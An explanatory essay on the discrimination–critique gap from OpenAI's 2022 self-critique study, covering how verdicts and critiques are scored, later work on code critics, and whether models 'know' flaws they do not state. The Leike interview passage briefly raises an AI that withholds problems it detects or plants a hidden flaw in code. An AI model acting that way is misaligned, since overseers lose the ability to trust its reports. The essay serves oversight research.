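# The discrimination–critique gap as evidence of knowledge a model cannot or will not articulate

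## Judging an answer and explaining what is wrong with it

The discrimination–critique gap is how much better a language model is at telling that an answer is flawed than at saying what the flaw is, with both abilities scored on the same scale. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and called it the "CD gap". They found a positive gap on their main task, summarizing, and took this as a sign that even large models may have "relevant knowledge they cannot or do not articulate as critiques". This interpretation matters because people who want to supervise AI systems on work too hard to check by hand would like those systems to report every problem they detect. A model that detects problems without reporting them makes such supervision harder, whatever the cause.

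### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues start from the base task of writing an answer to a question, which they call generation. Most of their results concern topic-based summarization, where the question asks about one aspect of a passage. One example passage is a story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does whatever is needed himself. It ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", a reference to the default character in the video game Minecraft. The question asks for a summary of the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom and then describes the king and the child who narrates.

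Discrimination is judging such an answer (flawed or not, or which of two answers is better) without saying why. Here the verdict is "flawed". A critique states a specific flaw in words, which a person or another model can check. Here the critique is that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and anyone can see from the last line of the passage that this is right. A reader could easily sense that the summary had missed the point of the story before working out what it had left out.

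### How a verdict becomes a number

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. So when the prompt asks whether there are any critiques of an answer, nobody has to wait for the word "Yes" or "No". The probabilities are already there, and Saunders and colleagues turn them into a critiqueability score:

$$\text{critiqueability score} = \frac{\Pr[\text{Yes}]}{\Pr[\text{Yes}] + \Pr[\text{No}]}$$

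Dividing by the sum of the "Yes" and "No" probabilities ignores any probability the model assigns to other tokens. If it gives "Yes" 0.45 and "No" 0.15, the score is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. In the paper's published samples, a rambling summary of coronavirus measures in Los Angeles scores 0.878, and a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights scores 0.510, almost an even split between "Yes" and "No".

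The score lets researchers rank answers from most to least suspect, but it doesn't show where the flaw is or what kind of flaw it is. The labels counted an answer as flawed if a human labeler had written a critique of it, and as flawless otherwise. Strictly speaking, then, the model learned to predict whether a labeler would find something to criticize.

### How people check a critique

In the 2022 work, labelers employed as hourly contractors read the passage, the answer and the critique, and marked whether the critique pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. The paper calls such a critique "helpful", though "valid" is the more common term. The labelers also rated severity as Minor, Medium, Major or Critical, with each level meant to be about twice as serious as the one below. When they wrote critiques themselves, they were told to stick to one issue at a time and to avoid remarks such as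 "This answer could be better".

The Pompeo summary shows how fine these judgments can be. A model wrote "principals" instead of "principles" in the summary, then produced five different critiques of that word. The labeler accepted the three that gave the correct spelling and rejected two that proposed adding an "l" or an "a". It is unclear whether the model noticed the flaw when it wrote the rejected critiques, since they identify the right word but give the wrong correction. The scoring rule counts them as failures.

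The same sample has a less visible problem. All five critiques are about a spelling mistake in a summary of a political argument. The score of 0.510 may reflect that mistake, or it may reflect something about the content that no critique mentions. A critique is confabulated if the flaw it names doesn't exist or isn't the reason for the verdict. When the flaw is real but didn't affect the verdict, a labeler who checks only validity will always accept the critique.

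The 2022 set-up placed the "Yes" in the prompt, which forced the model to produce a critique even of a perfect answer. The critiqueability score, rather than the existence of a critique, therefore shows whether the model rated the answer as flawed.

Researchers still judge critiques by their validity and severity, but now on much harder material. Models have become strong critics since 2022, though they still make up flaws. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, classifies the flaws they raise as valid or hallucinated, and as Critical or Minor. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the pooled Critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised were hallucinated, compared with at least 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which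 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, 60.0% to 48.2%, although its individual criticisms were less often correct.

### Why overseers want more than a verdict

Suppose a person has to decide whether to accept a long answer from a system that understands the subject better than they do, and a second model scores the answer 0.9 for "flawed". To check that score, the person would have to evaluate the whole answer themselves, which is the job they needed help with.

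Checking one named flaw is much less work than checking a whole answer. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50-page proof. Confirming that all of it is valid may be infeasible, but checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before is often manageable. They define a critique as a claim plus a "witness", an object such as a counterexample or a failing test that a verifier can assess from a short excerpt of the answer. A valid witness proves the answer wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if the critics who examined it found no valid witness. Some subjects, such as matters of taste, do not supply witnesses.

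Weak judges seem to be good enough when witnesses exist. Marro and colleagues had eight models set each other mathematics questions and attack each other's answers, with people ruling on the disputed claims. They then replaced the people with each model in turn. Even when GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight, was the judge, the ranking of the models barely changed (the rank correlation with the human-judged ranking was at least 0.98). OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that human evaluators who read summaries with a deliberately planted flaw spotted it 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time when they also saw model-written critiques.

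Another argument for critiques is that they can help supervisors catch flaws they would miss on their own. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no human has yet discovered. Labelers asked whether a piece of code is secure will pass code that contains it, and a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a programmer who would never have found it could confirm it once told where to look. Critiques can't help in this way when the model detects a vulnerability but cannot explain it, which is why Saunders and colleagues wanted to measure the discrimination–critique gap.

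### Training, and reasoning before the answer

Much of the later evidence depends on how a model learned to judge or criticize. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that already predicts text and train it further on examples of the output they want, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. The 2022 models had only this kind of fine-tuning, on data that included human verdicts and critiques. One limitation Saunders and colleagues list is that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written.

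Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of examples to copy. The model writes several responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a newer variant for subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A critic trained on scores can learn to find flaws that no labeler wrote down, but it can also learn whatever else earns a high score, including writing critiques that merely sound convincing.

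Current models also often reason step by step before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, which complicates the definitions of discrimination and critique. The 2022 critiqueability score came from a single token with no reasoning before it. A model that writes out its reasoning before concluding "flawed" may well have already stated the flaw. Any comparison of the two abilities has to specify whether that reasoning counts as a critique.

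### Looking inside the model

What a model writes is one source of evidence about what it has picked up. Another is its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. To read them, researchers train probes, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes as small classifiers that work on a larger model's activations and leave the model itself unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, and it can be very simple. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) takes a collection of attempts at problems, some of which passed and some of which failed, and computes

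$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{pass}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{fail})$$

where *h* is the list of activations for one attempt, averaged or otherwise pooled over its tokens. The result, *v*, is a direction that points from typical failures towards typical passes. The probe's score for an attempt is how far its activations lie along that direction. No one asks the model for its opinion at any stage.

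Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an AUROC of 0.8 means that the probe orders four pairs out of five correctly. Since AUROC needs only a ranking, it also works for the critiqueability score, and researchers can use it to compare what a model outputs with what its activations contain on one scale.

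A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A stronger test is to push the activations along the probe's direction and watch the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a consistent shift in behavior as evidence that the representation influences the behavior, but warns that such a push can also disturb other things in the network.

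### People who can tell but cannot say

People show the same gap. Saunders and colleagues point out that people tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why a given photo shows a cat and not a dog. Pointed ears don't settle it, since plenty of dogs have them. They also note that someone can know how to smile for a camera but have trouble articulating why another person's smile looks inauthentic. They use the smile to illustrate the gap between doing something and explaining it, but it also illustrates the gap between judging and explaining, since most people can spot a fake smile and few could write a useful critique of one.

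*Finding cancer in mammograms* recounts an experiment in which Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists detected abnormalities at better than chance, but when asked to mark the location on a blank outline, they did no better than chance. Evans and colleagues concluded that a brief look gives an overall "gist" that doesn't include where the abnormality is. Getting this gist takes expertise. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that untrained people stayed at chance even with unlimited time.

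In that line of work, radiologists pick up the same signal even in images of the opposite breast and in images taken before the abnormality appeared. Those images presumably contain no lesion to point to. The verdict "abnormal" still carries information about the patient, but even a perfectly articulate radiologist could not turn it into a critique of the image. The cat example is different because the distinguishing features are visible and the difficulty is putting them into words.

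A language model that judges answers accurately but gives no valid critiques could be in either situation. Its output would look the same in both, which leaves open what the model knows about why an answer is flawed.

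## The 2022 OpenAI experiment that measured the gap

To measure how much better a model is at judging than at critiquing, Saunders and colleagues had to score yes-or-no judgments and written critiques on the same scale. They also needed the judge and the critic to have the same knowledge, because a judge that knew more could outperform the critic for that reason alone. They therefore trained one model to do both.

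### One model for every task

The labelers wrote over 6,000 topical questions about more than 2,000 passages, and a summary answering each one. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news), and those used for training had fewer than 2,048 tokens. Each passage had one to eight questions, usually including one about a topic the passage didn't cover, for which the right answer was empty. The labelers were told to choose topics that couldn't be resolved by a keyword search.

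Most of the other tasks needed model output, so the team collected data in rounds. A model trained only on the labelers' summaries wrote new summaries, which labelers judged and critiqued. The next model wrote critiques, and labelers marked each one as valid or not. By the end, the summarization training set held 6,235 summaries, 31,279 verdicts, 15,277 critiques, 41,724 judgments of critiques and 14,323 revised summaries.

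Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pre-trained models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The models had been pre-trained on different data, so the team ranked them by loss on held-out fine-tuning data instead of by size. This loss, which the team called "model scale", measures how badly a model predicts what the labelers wrote.

Each of the five models learned all the tasks together. The training text always gave the passage first, then the question, answer, verdict and critique. After a model outputs "Yes" to the question about flaws, it can therefore go on to write the critique with the same weights and the same preceding text. Saunders and colleagues argued that joint training leaves no "capability asymmetry" between the model that writes the answers and the model that criticizes them, so if one "knows about" a mistake, the other should too. The same reasoning applies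 to the model that judges the answers. Without joint training, a positive gap might only mean that the judge was the better network.

However, the training set had about twice as many verdicts as critiques, and a verdict is one token while a critique is a whole sentence. A model could have all the knowledge it needs for both tasks and still do worse at critiquing, which is harder and which it had practiced less.

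The team also built four synthetic tasks in which a program instead of a labeler checks both answers and critiques. One task is adding two six-digit numbers. If the model answers 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. For these tasks, each model trained on 100,000 correct answers, then on 100,000 verdicts and 50,000 critiques of answers that a model of its own size had produced. Half of those answers were wrong.

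### Scoring a judge and a critic by the answers they pick

The common scale is the quality of the answer that survives a selection. The model answers the same question several times, something picks one of the answers, and a person (or the checking program) says how good the pick is. Saunders and colleagues define three quantities this way:

- **G**, for generation, is the average quality of a single sampled answer, with no selection at all.
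- **D**, for discrimination, is the quality of the best of N answers according to the model's own critiqueability score.
- **C**, for critique, is the quality of the best of N answers according to critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person rates how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe valid critique wins. An invalid critique counts as the least severe of all.

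The CD gap is D minus C. The GD gap (D minus G) measures how much the model's verdicts improve on its average answer, and the GC gap (C minus G) measures the same improvement for its critiques.

Simple accuracy has two problems as a measure here. Better models write fewer flawed answers, so the accuracy of a judge that labels answers "flawed" at a fixed rate depends on which model wrote them. A judge can also score well by recognizing that a question is hard, without detecting anything about the answer. Having the judge choose between answers to the same question removes this second problem.

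For the main results N is 2. The labelers assessed the picks in several ways: a rating from 1 to 7, whether they could find any flaw, and a win rate against an unselected answer. On win rate, G is always 50%, and D and C can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

or 75% when N is 2. The formula treats the unselected answer as one of the N draws. Half the time a perfect judge keeps that very answer, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time it keeps a better one, which counts as a full win. That gives ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or ¾.

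### A worked example

If a hypothetical model gets half its answers right and answers a question twice, both answers will be right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time. Choosing between them matters only in the remaining half of cases, when one is right and the other wrong.

Suppose the discriminator ranks a mixed pair correctly 90% of the time. It ends up with a correct answer in

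$$D = 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.70$$

of all cases. Now suppose the critic names the flaw in 60% of flawed answers and never raises a false alarm. When it misses the flaw, the two answers look equally good and a coin toss decides:

$$C = 0.25 + 0.5 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = 0.65$$

The gap is 5 points. Even a perfect judge would only reach 75%, because nothing can rescue a pair of wrong answers. (That this equals the ceiling on the win rate is a coincidence of the numbers.)

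A difference of five points looks small when the critic gives no valid critique for 40% of flawed answers, because the coin toss hides many of those misses. To match this discriminator, the critic would have to name the flaw in 80% of flawed answers rather than 90%.

The size of the gap also depends on how often the pairs are mixed. If the same model got 80% of its answers right, only 32% of pairs would be mixed, and a judge and critic of the same ability as before would be 3.2 points apart. The win-rate scale halves differences when answers are simply right or wrong, so the original 5-point gap would be 2.5 points. Neither effect changes whether the gap is positive or negative, but they make its size in points hard to compare across tasks or models.

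### Where the gap appeared

Saunders and colleagues plot the gaps as curves over model scale without giving their sizes as numbers, so the findings mostly concern direction. The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where a model could not do the task at all. This means that both verdicts and critiques were good enough to improve on an average answer. The CD gap varied with the task.

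| Task | What the model has to produce | What a critique names | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A summary of one aspect of a passage | Any shortcoming | Positive |
| 3-SAT | True/false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula | A clause that is not satisfied | Positive |
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
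| Alphabetize | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE | Answers to two multiple-choice questions on a passage | A wrong answer and the correct one | Negative |

On three of the five tasks, choosing answers by the model's critiques gave better results than choosing them by its verdicts. This fits poorly with any general claim that models know more about flaws than they articulate, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that gaps are "task-specific". They still expected the gap to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks, where overseers most need critiques.

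On summarization, the gap stayed roughly constant from the weakest model to the strongest because critiques and verdicts improved at about the same rate. Larger models wrote valid critiques of their own answers more often, even though those answers were harder to fault. On most of the synthetic tasks, D fell relative to C as models grew. On RACE, where critiques were close to perfect, D rose relative to C.

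The flat line on summarization could hide progress because the share of mixed pairs, in which only one summary is perfect, rises with model strength. Labelers found no fault with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and with more than 30% of the strongest model's. If two draws are independent, about 26% of pairs are mixed at the lower figure and 42% at the higher. When the measure is whether an answer is perfect, the overall gap in points could therefore stay constant while the critic slowly catches up on each mixed pair. The published curves are too noisy to test this, but the lack of a trend in the gap does not show that models made no progress in putting knowledge into words.

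### Why critiques can beat verdicts

A negative gap, in which a model can name a flaw in an answer it can't recognize as flawed, is mostly explained by how C works. A person or a program checks every critique and throws out the wrong ones. Wrong guesses by the critic therefore don't lower C, while the discriminator has to score each answer without such a check.

More invented numbers make the advantage visible. Give the discriminator no ability at all, so that it picks the right answer from a mixed pair half the time and ends with a correct answer in 50% of cases. Let the critic be just as ignorant about which answers are flawed, but let it propose a specific flaw every time, and suppose the guess happens to be right for 30% of flawed answers. The checker rejects everything else, including every guess about a correct answer. The critic now reaches

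$$0.25 + 0.5 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.575$$

and beats the discriminator by 7.5 points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a bit of search against the truth that D does not get. They expected the effect to fade in larger models, and they considered it a real benefit of having a human in the loop, not just an artifact.

Such guessing can come naturally on RACE, where a model can criticize a pair of multiple-choice answers by answering one of the questions again. If the new answer differs from the old one and the program confirms it, the critique is valid, even though the model never had to decide whether the original was wrong.

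Critiques could also score higher for other reasons. Writing a flaw down may help a model judge an answer, much as step-by-step reasoning does, and a critique uses more computation than a one-token verdict. For a fairer comparison, Saunders and colleagues proposed replacing the human check with the model's helpfulness score, the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether a critique is valid. They suspected that D would then score higher on the synthetic tasks as well, but did not test this.

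On summarization, the critic had the same advantage but still scored lower than the discriminator, which makes the positive gap there harder to dismiss. However, labeler errors can widen the gap. If a labeler wrongly rejects a valid critique, the critic loses credit for a flaw it did name, while the discriminator's score doesn't change.

### More critiques, and a test on misleading answers

A single critique can understate what a model is able to articulate, since the flaw might turn up in a later attempt, so Saunders and colleagues had the model write eight critiques of each answer. In one variant, the model chose the critique with the highest helpfulness score, and the labeler saw only that one. In another, the labeler saw all eight and judged the answer by the most severe valid one. Choosing the best of eight worked better than using a single critique, and showing all eight worked better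 still. Even so, the critiques seemed to perform worse than the discriminator.

The researchers also tried removing the labeler and letting the helpfulness score alone decide which answer was worse. One critique then did about as well as it had with a human check, and eight critiques brought no clear improvement. The results were noisy throughout. With the labeler back in place, picking the best of four answers worked better than picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight may have been worse than picking the best of four. When a selection method does worse with more answers to choose from, it is usually rewarding something other than quality.

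All of these comparisons rely on labelers to judge how good a summary is, and labelers overlook flaws. A further test avoided this problem by using honest and deliberately misleading summaries that labelers had written. Each misleading summary contained a severe flaw that a reader would take a long time to find. One said that soldiers came for a woman's mother, when they had taken her father. Because the writer planted the flaw, the right answer was known without anyone having to find it.

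Saunders and colleagues tested two ways of using their largest model to tell the honest summary from the misleading one in each pair. The first used the model's critiqueability score for each summary. The second had the model write N critiques of each summary and used the highest helpfulness score among them. The second method improved as N grew, but it never matched the first and seemed to be leveling off below it.

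This is probably the cleanest evidence of a gap in the paper, because the truth doesn't depend on a labeler noticing anything and neither side gets human help. But the critique route could fail at either of two steps. The model might not write down the flaw, or it might write it down and then give a higher helpfulness score to a quibble about the honest summary. The second would be a scoring failure, since the model did articulate the flaw. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their helpfulness score may favor nit-picky critiques over severe ones.

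### The claim and its caveats

In the abstract, Saunders and colleagues hedge their claim about unarticulated knowledge with "suggest" and "may". They are firmer in the list of contributions, where they describe the absence of a trend as "implying that larger models still have relevant knowledge they don't articulate". They put "know about" in quotation marks and do not define it.

In its blog post of June 13, 2022, OpenAI dropped the word "may" and took the models' better verdicts as "indicating they know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". That sentence also omits the quotation marks around "know about". The post is about summarization, where the gap was positive, and leaves out the tasks where it was negative. Someone who read only the post would reasonably take the gap for a general fact about language models.

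The paper has substantial caveats. Different labelers agreed only about 75% of the time when they compared answers, and no more often when they compared critiques. Labelers working alone found a flaw in 54% of the model's summaries, while those who could see model-written critiques found one in 78%. Some of the extra flaws were trivial, but the difference suggests that the unaided judgments behind the gap measurements missed many flaws. If the discriminator has learned to miss the same flaws as the labelers, the measurement counts those misses as correct.

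Saunders and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of C is "not necessarily canonical" and that they chose it because it was convenient to measure. The summaries took people only about ten minutes to evaluate, so the results might not carry over to work that is hard to check. They add that a discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and that some problems may be impossible to put into words. The trained models wrote valid critiques more often than InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model with no training on the task, but much less often than people did. Better training might therefore have closed some of the gap without revealing much about hidden knowledge.

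### How readers took it

A reader on the forum LessWrong opened a discussion of the blog post by calling the result concerning. Aditya Jain was less worried, arguing that a model that detects a flaw without explaining it isn't hiding knowledge, because it doesn't yet have the knowledge needed to explain it. Jain also said the interesting part was the negative gaps, which the blog post had left out.

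Others in the discussion doubted that the flat trend meant much. The gap would close only if critiques improved faster than verdicts, and they saw no particular reason to expect that. One commenter predicted that ordinary techniques would shrink the gap, such as sampling many critiques and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step about what was wrong. In the commenter's view, the gap would become interesting only if it remained after all of these had been tried. The eight-critique variants had already partly tested the prediction, narrowing the gap without closing it, but nobody had tried step-by-step reasoning.

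The idea stayed important within OpenAI. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, who was the 2022 paper's last author and by then co-led the company's team for aligning superhuman AI, said that a large gap would be "very worrying" because it would mean either that many problems were escaping oversight or that the assistant was "not trying very hard to help you". A small gap would be reassuring, because if one copy of a model had planted a hidden flaw in some code, another copy would presumably recognize and report it.

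Leike described a simpler way to measure the gap. A researcher plants a subtle flaw in a copy of a good answer and trains the model to tell the two versions apart, then asks it to critique the flawed copy. The researcher records how often the model picks the right version and how often its critiques mention the planted flaw. These two percentages need converting before they can be subtracted, because guessing between two versions is right half the time, while guessing at a flaw is almost never right. In the worked example above, the raw figures would be 90% and 60%, an apparent gap of 30 points where the best-of-2 method gives 5.

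In the interview, Leike and Filan also discuss an assumption that the 2022 paper leaves mostly implicit. D measures what the model knows only if training a discriminator draws that knowledge out. Leike thought it should, given enough data, because fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network and so can reach information stored anywhere in it. Filan was less sure that a discriminator would learn to detect real problems rather than just things that look like problems to people. Leike replied that planted flaws help here, because someone can check why the altered version is worse.

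### What happened when OpenAI tried again

A year later, OpenAI researchers tested this on much stronger models. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train critics from the GPT-4 family to describe the bugs, and separately trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. To make the discriminators as good as possible, they added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data.

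McAleese and colleagues found that the critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. If the discriminator had captured everything the model knew, the critics should rarely have caught a bug that it missed. The discriminator's scores were also a poor guide to how well the critics did in general. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract "what the model knows", and left the gap to future work.

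The 54% comes from cases selected because the discriminator had failed, so it can't show whether the critics or the discriminators were better overall. The two were also trained differently, so they weren't on the equal footing that joint training provided in 2022. But the result is a problem for the original argument, which treats the verdict as the fuller record of what a model has noticed, because here the critiques contained a lot that the verdicts lacked. A model can fail to reflect some flaws in its verdicts and leave others out of its critiques, and these failures can cancel out when C is subtracted from D.

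No work published up to December 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 measurement on newer models. Saunders and colleagues warned that their set-up needs large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training, which may be part of the reason. Without a repeat, the finding that the gap doesn't shrink with scale still rests on five models from 2022, none of which reasoned before giving a verdict.

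In a recent study, Marro and colleagues compared how well eight models answer mathematics questions with how well they critique answers, using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. Across all eight models, the agreement rate was between 88% and 96%. This comparison of G with C suggests that critiquing can be far easier than answering. Marro and colleagues did not collect separate verdicts without critiques, so their study does not measure the CD gap.

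*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) comes closer to separating a verdict from the reason for it. Its judges check whether an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. They give a verdict and a list of findings, each with a reason chosen from a fixed list, and get credit only if they name the right document and the right reason. A judge that flags the right document for a "content error" gets no credit, even though it has detected a problem. But choosing a reason from a list is much easier than writing a critique, so the method could miss the kind of difficulty that the 2022 experiment tried to measure.

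In medicine, models can show the opposite failure: they find the relevant sentence but cannot tell whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tests models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Models often flagged both. On one test set, in an average of 38% of those failures, the model had cited the erroneous sentence in the flawed note and the corresponding sentence in the correct one.

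## The argument from the gap to unstated knowledge

The CD gap is a difference between two averages, and it takes several more steps to get from there to knowledge that the model has but does not state. Saunders and colleagues never write these steps out, but their conclusion needs something like the following:

1. The model's verdicts on flawed answers are reliably right.
2. The best explanation is that the model represents the flaw, meaning that its internal computation carries information about what is wrong.
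3. A model that represents a flaw could name it, unless something prevents or deters it.
4. For some of the same answers, the model names no valid flaw.
5. So the model knows of flaws that its critiques leave out.

Researchers can check steps 1 and 4 by counting. Step 2 is an inference, and it fails if the model can reach correct verdicts for reasons unrelated to the flaw, such as the length of the answer. Step 3 is an assumption about how a network's representations relate to its output.

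That assumption can also work against the argument. If a model that represents a flaw can normally name it, then a missing critique is evidence that the model did not represent the flaw. Someone who accepts steps 1, 3 and 4 can therefore reject step 2 and conclude that the verdicts come from somewhere else. To resist this, a defender has to show, with evidence beyond the missing critique, that something prevented or deterred the model from naming the flaw. Otherwise the "unless" clause could explain away any failure to name a flaw.

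Step 1 needs the word "reliably" because a judge that calls every answer flawed is right about every flawed answer. True belief alone is not knowledge, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, since a person can arrive at a truth by guessing. Suppose a judge flags 80 of 100 flawed answers, but also 30 of 100 sound ones. If it guesses "flawed" 30% of the time whenever it detects nothing, the number of flawed answers it really detects, *x*, satisfies

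$$x + 0.3\,(100 - x) = 80$$

which makes *x* about 71. The other nine are lucky hits. If the model gives no valid critique of those nine, it isn't leaving out anything it knew.

### Knowing that an answer is flawed and knowing what the flaw is

Casting out nines, a schoolroom check, shows that the 2022 paper's sample sum, 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, is wrong. The method adds up a number's digits, then the digits of the result, until one digit is left. The two numbers being added reduce to 4 and 5, which make 9, so the correct total must also reduce to 9, but the given answer reduces to 1. Someone who runs the check learns that the answer is wrong but not which digit to correct, because the check would come out the same if a different digit were one too high.

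Logicians can write the difference compactly. Let *F(x)* mean "*x* is a flaw in this answer" and let *K* mean "the model knows that". Knowing that the answer is flawed is then

$$K\,\exists x\,F(x)$$

and knowing what the flaw is is

$$\exists x\,K\,F(x)$$

Someone who knows what the flaw is also knows that there is one, but the reverse does not hold.

A model that outputs "Yes" when the prompt asks about flaws has already stated that the answer is flawed. So if the gap is evidence of unstated knowledge, it must be knowledge of what the flaw is. But D only measures how well the model tells better answers from worse ones. The 2022 scoring doesn't check whether a verdict was based on the flaw that makes the answer worse, so the claim that the model knows what is wrong depends entirely on step 2.

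Saunders and colleagues clearly have this stronger knowledge in mind. They would consider the gap closed if a model could explain to people why each poor answer is poor. They doubt that this is always possible, since heuristic or statistical arguments may often be correct but hard to spell out. Casting out nines is a mild example, because a person can fully explain the check, but the explanation doesn't identify a wrong digit.

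### Counting answer by answer

Steps 1 and 4 concern the same answers, but averages can't show whether the model succeeds at judging and fails at critiquing the same ones. Suppose a judge catches 80 of 100 flawed answers and a critic names a valid flaw in 60 of them. At most 60 of the judge's 80 catches can have an explanation, so at least 20 have none. That number rises to 40 if the judge catches all 40 answers in which the critic names no valid flaw.

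Now suppose that each succeeds on 60. The average gap is zero. The judge and the critic may succeed on exactly the same answers, in which case the critic explains everything the judge catches. Or the judge may catch all 40 answers that the critic fails on, which leaves two-thirds of its catches unexplained. In general, if the judge catches *d* of *n* flawed answers and the critic explains *c*, the number *u* that the judge catches and the critic doesn't explain lies in the range

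$$\max(0,\; d - c) \;\le\; u \;\le\; \min(d,\; n - c)$$

| Judge catches | Critic explains | Average gap | Fewest unexplained catches | Unexplained catches if successes are unrelated | Most unexplained catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 32 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | −20 | 0 | 12 | 20 |

Success at detecting a flaw and success at naming it are probably correlated, since obvious flaws make both easier. That would bring the true number closer to the minimum, but how much closer has to be measured.

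The average gap equals the number of flaws that only the judge catches minus the number that only the critic names. Both numbers can be large even when the gap is small. OpenAI's 2024 work on code critics suggests that critics find many flaws that discriminators miss. So the model may have recognized some wrong sums that it couldn't explain, even though the gap on addition was negative. The positive gap on summarization is likewise a weak guide to how many flawed summaries the model recognized but couldn't explain.

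The 2022 scores don't even guarantee the minimum in the table, because D and C measure the quality of the answer chosen from a pair. A judge can raise D by preferring the less bad of two bad summaries, without sorting answers into flawed and flawless. Counting catches also requires a cutoff for the critiqueability score, and a lower cutoff produces more catches.

Saunders and colleagues print some answer-by-answer data in an appendix. They chose ten answers at random and had their largest model score each one for flaws and write eight critiques of it. After they removed duplicates, a labeler marked the remaining critiques as valid or not. All five answers that scored above 0.5 received at least one valid critique, so with that cutoff the item-level gap in this tiny sample is zero. Four of the five answers that scored below 0.5 also received a valid critique, so the model identified flaws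 in its critiques of those answers that it had missed when scoring them.

However, eight attempts are generous. A critique picked at random from the published lists for the five high-scoring answers would be invalid about a third of the time. The item-level gap for the same model on the same answers is therefore zero with eight attempts and about a third with one.

The labeler's marks are another source of error. For one answer, a single sentence about a world with an eighth day, the labeler accepted the critique that it "could mention the Transitioners" but rejected the critique that it "should mention the Transitioners". If the model had written only one of these critiques, that one word would have decided whether the answer counted as explained.

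### What counts as knowing

Even perfect answer-by-answer data would not settle whether "knows" is the right word in step 5. Philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires, and whether the argument succeeds depends on which account one accepts.

Reliabilists hold that a true belief is knowledge if it is formed in a way that reliably leads to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a version that compares such a belief to a reliable thermometer. A thermometer can be reliable without having reasons for its readings. Olsson writes in a bibliography of the subject that reliabilism can explain how someone knows something without knowing that they know it. Some AI researchers use a related definition, in which a model knows a fact if it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

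Philosophers often cite the example of chicken sexers. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) describes experts who sort around a thousand day-old chicks an hour by sex, with close to perfect accuracy, and who often can't say how they do it. One of them said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." A reliabilist would agree that this person knew. By the same standard, a model knows that an answer is flawed if its verdicts are accurate enough.

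But the example supports less of the argument than it seems to. The sexer can't state the evidence for the verdict, which is some detail of the chick's anatomy, whereas a critic has to state the flaw that makes the verdict true. The evidence and the flaw can be quite different. A model that judges answers by their length could report its evidence in full ("long answers to this sort of question are usually wrong") without giving a valid critique.

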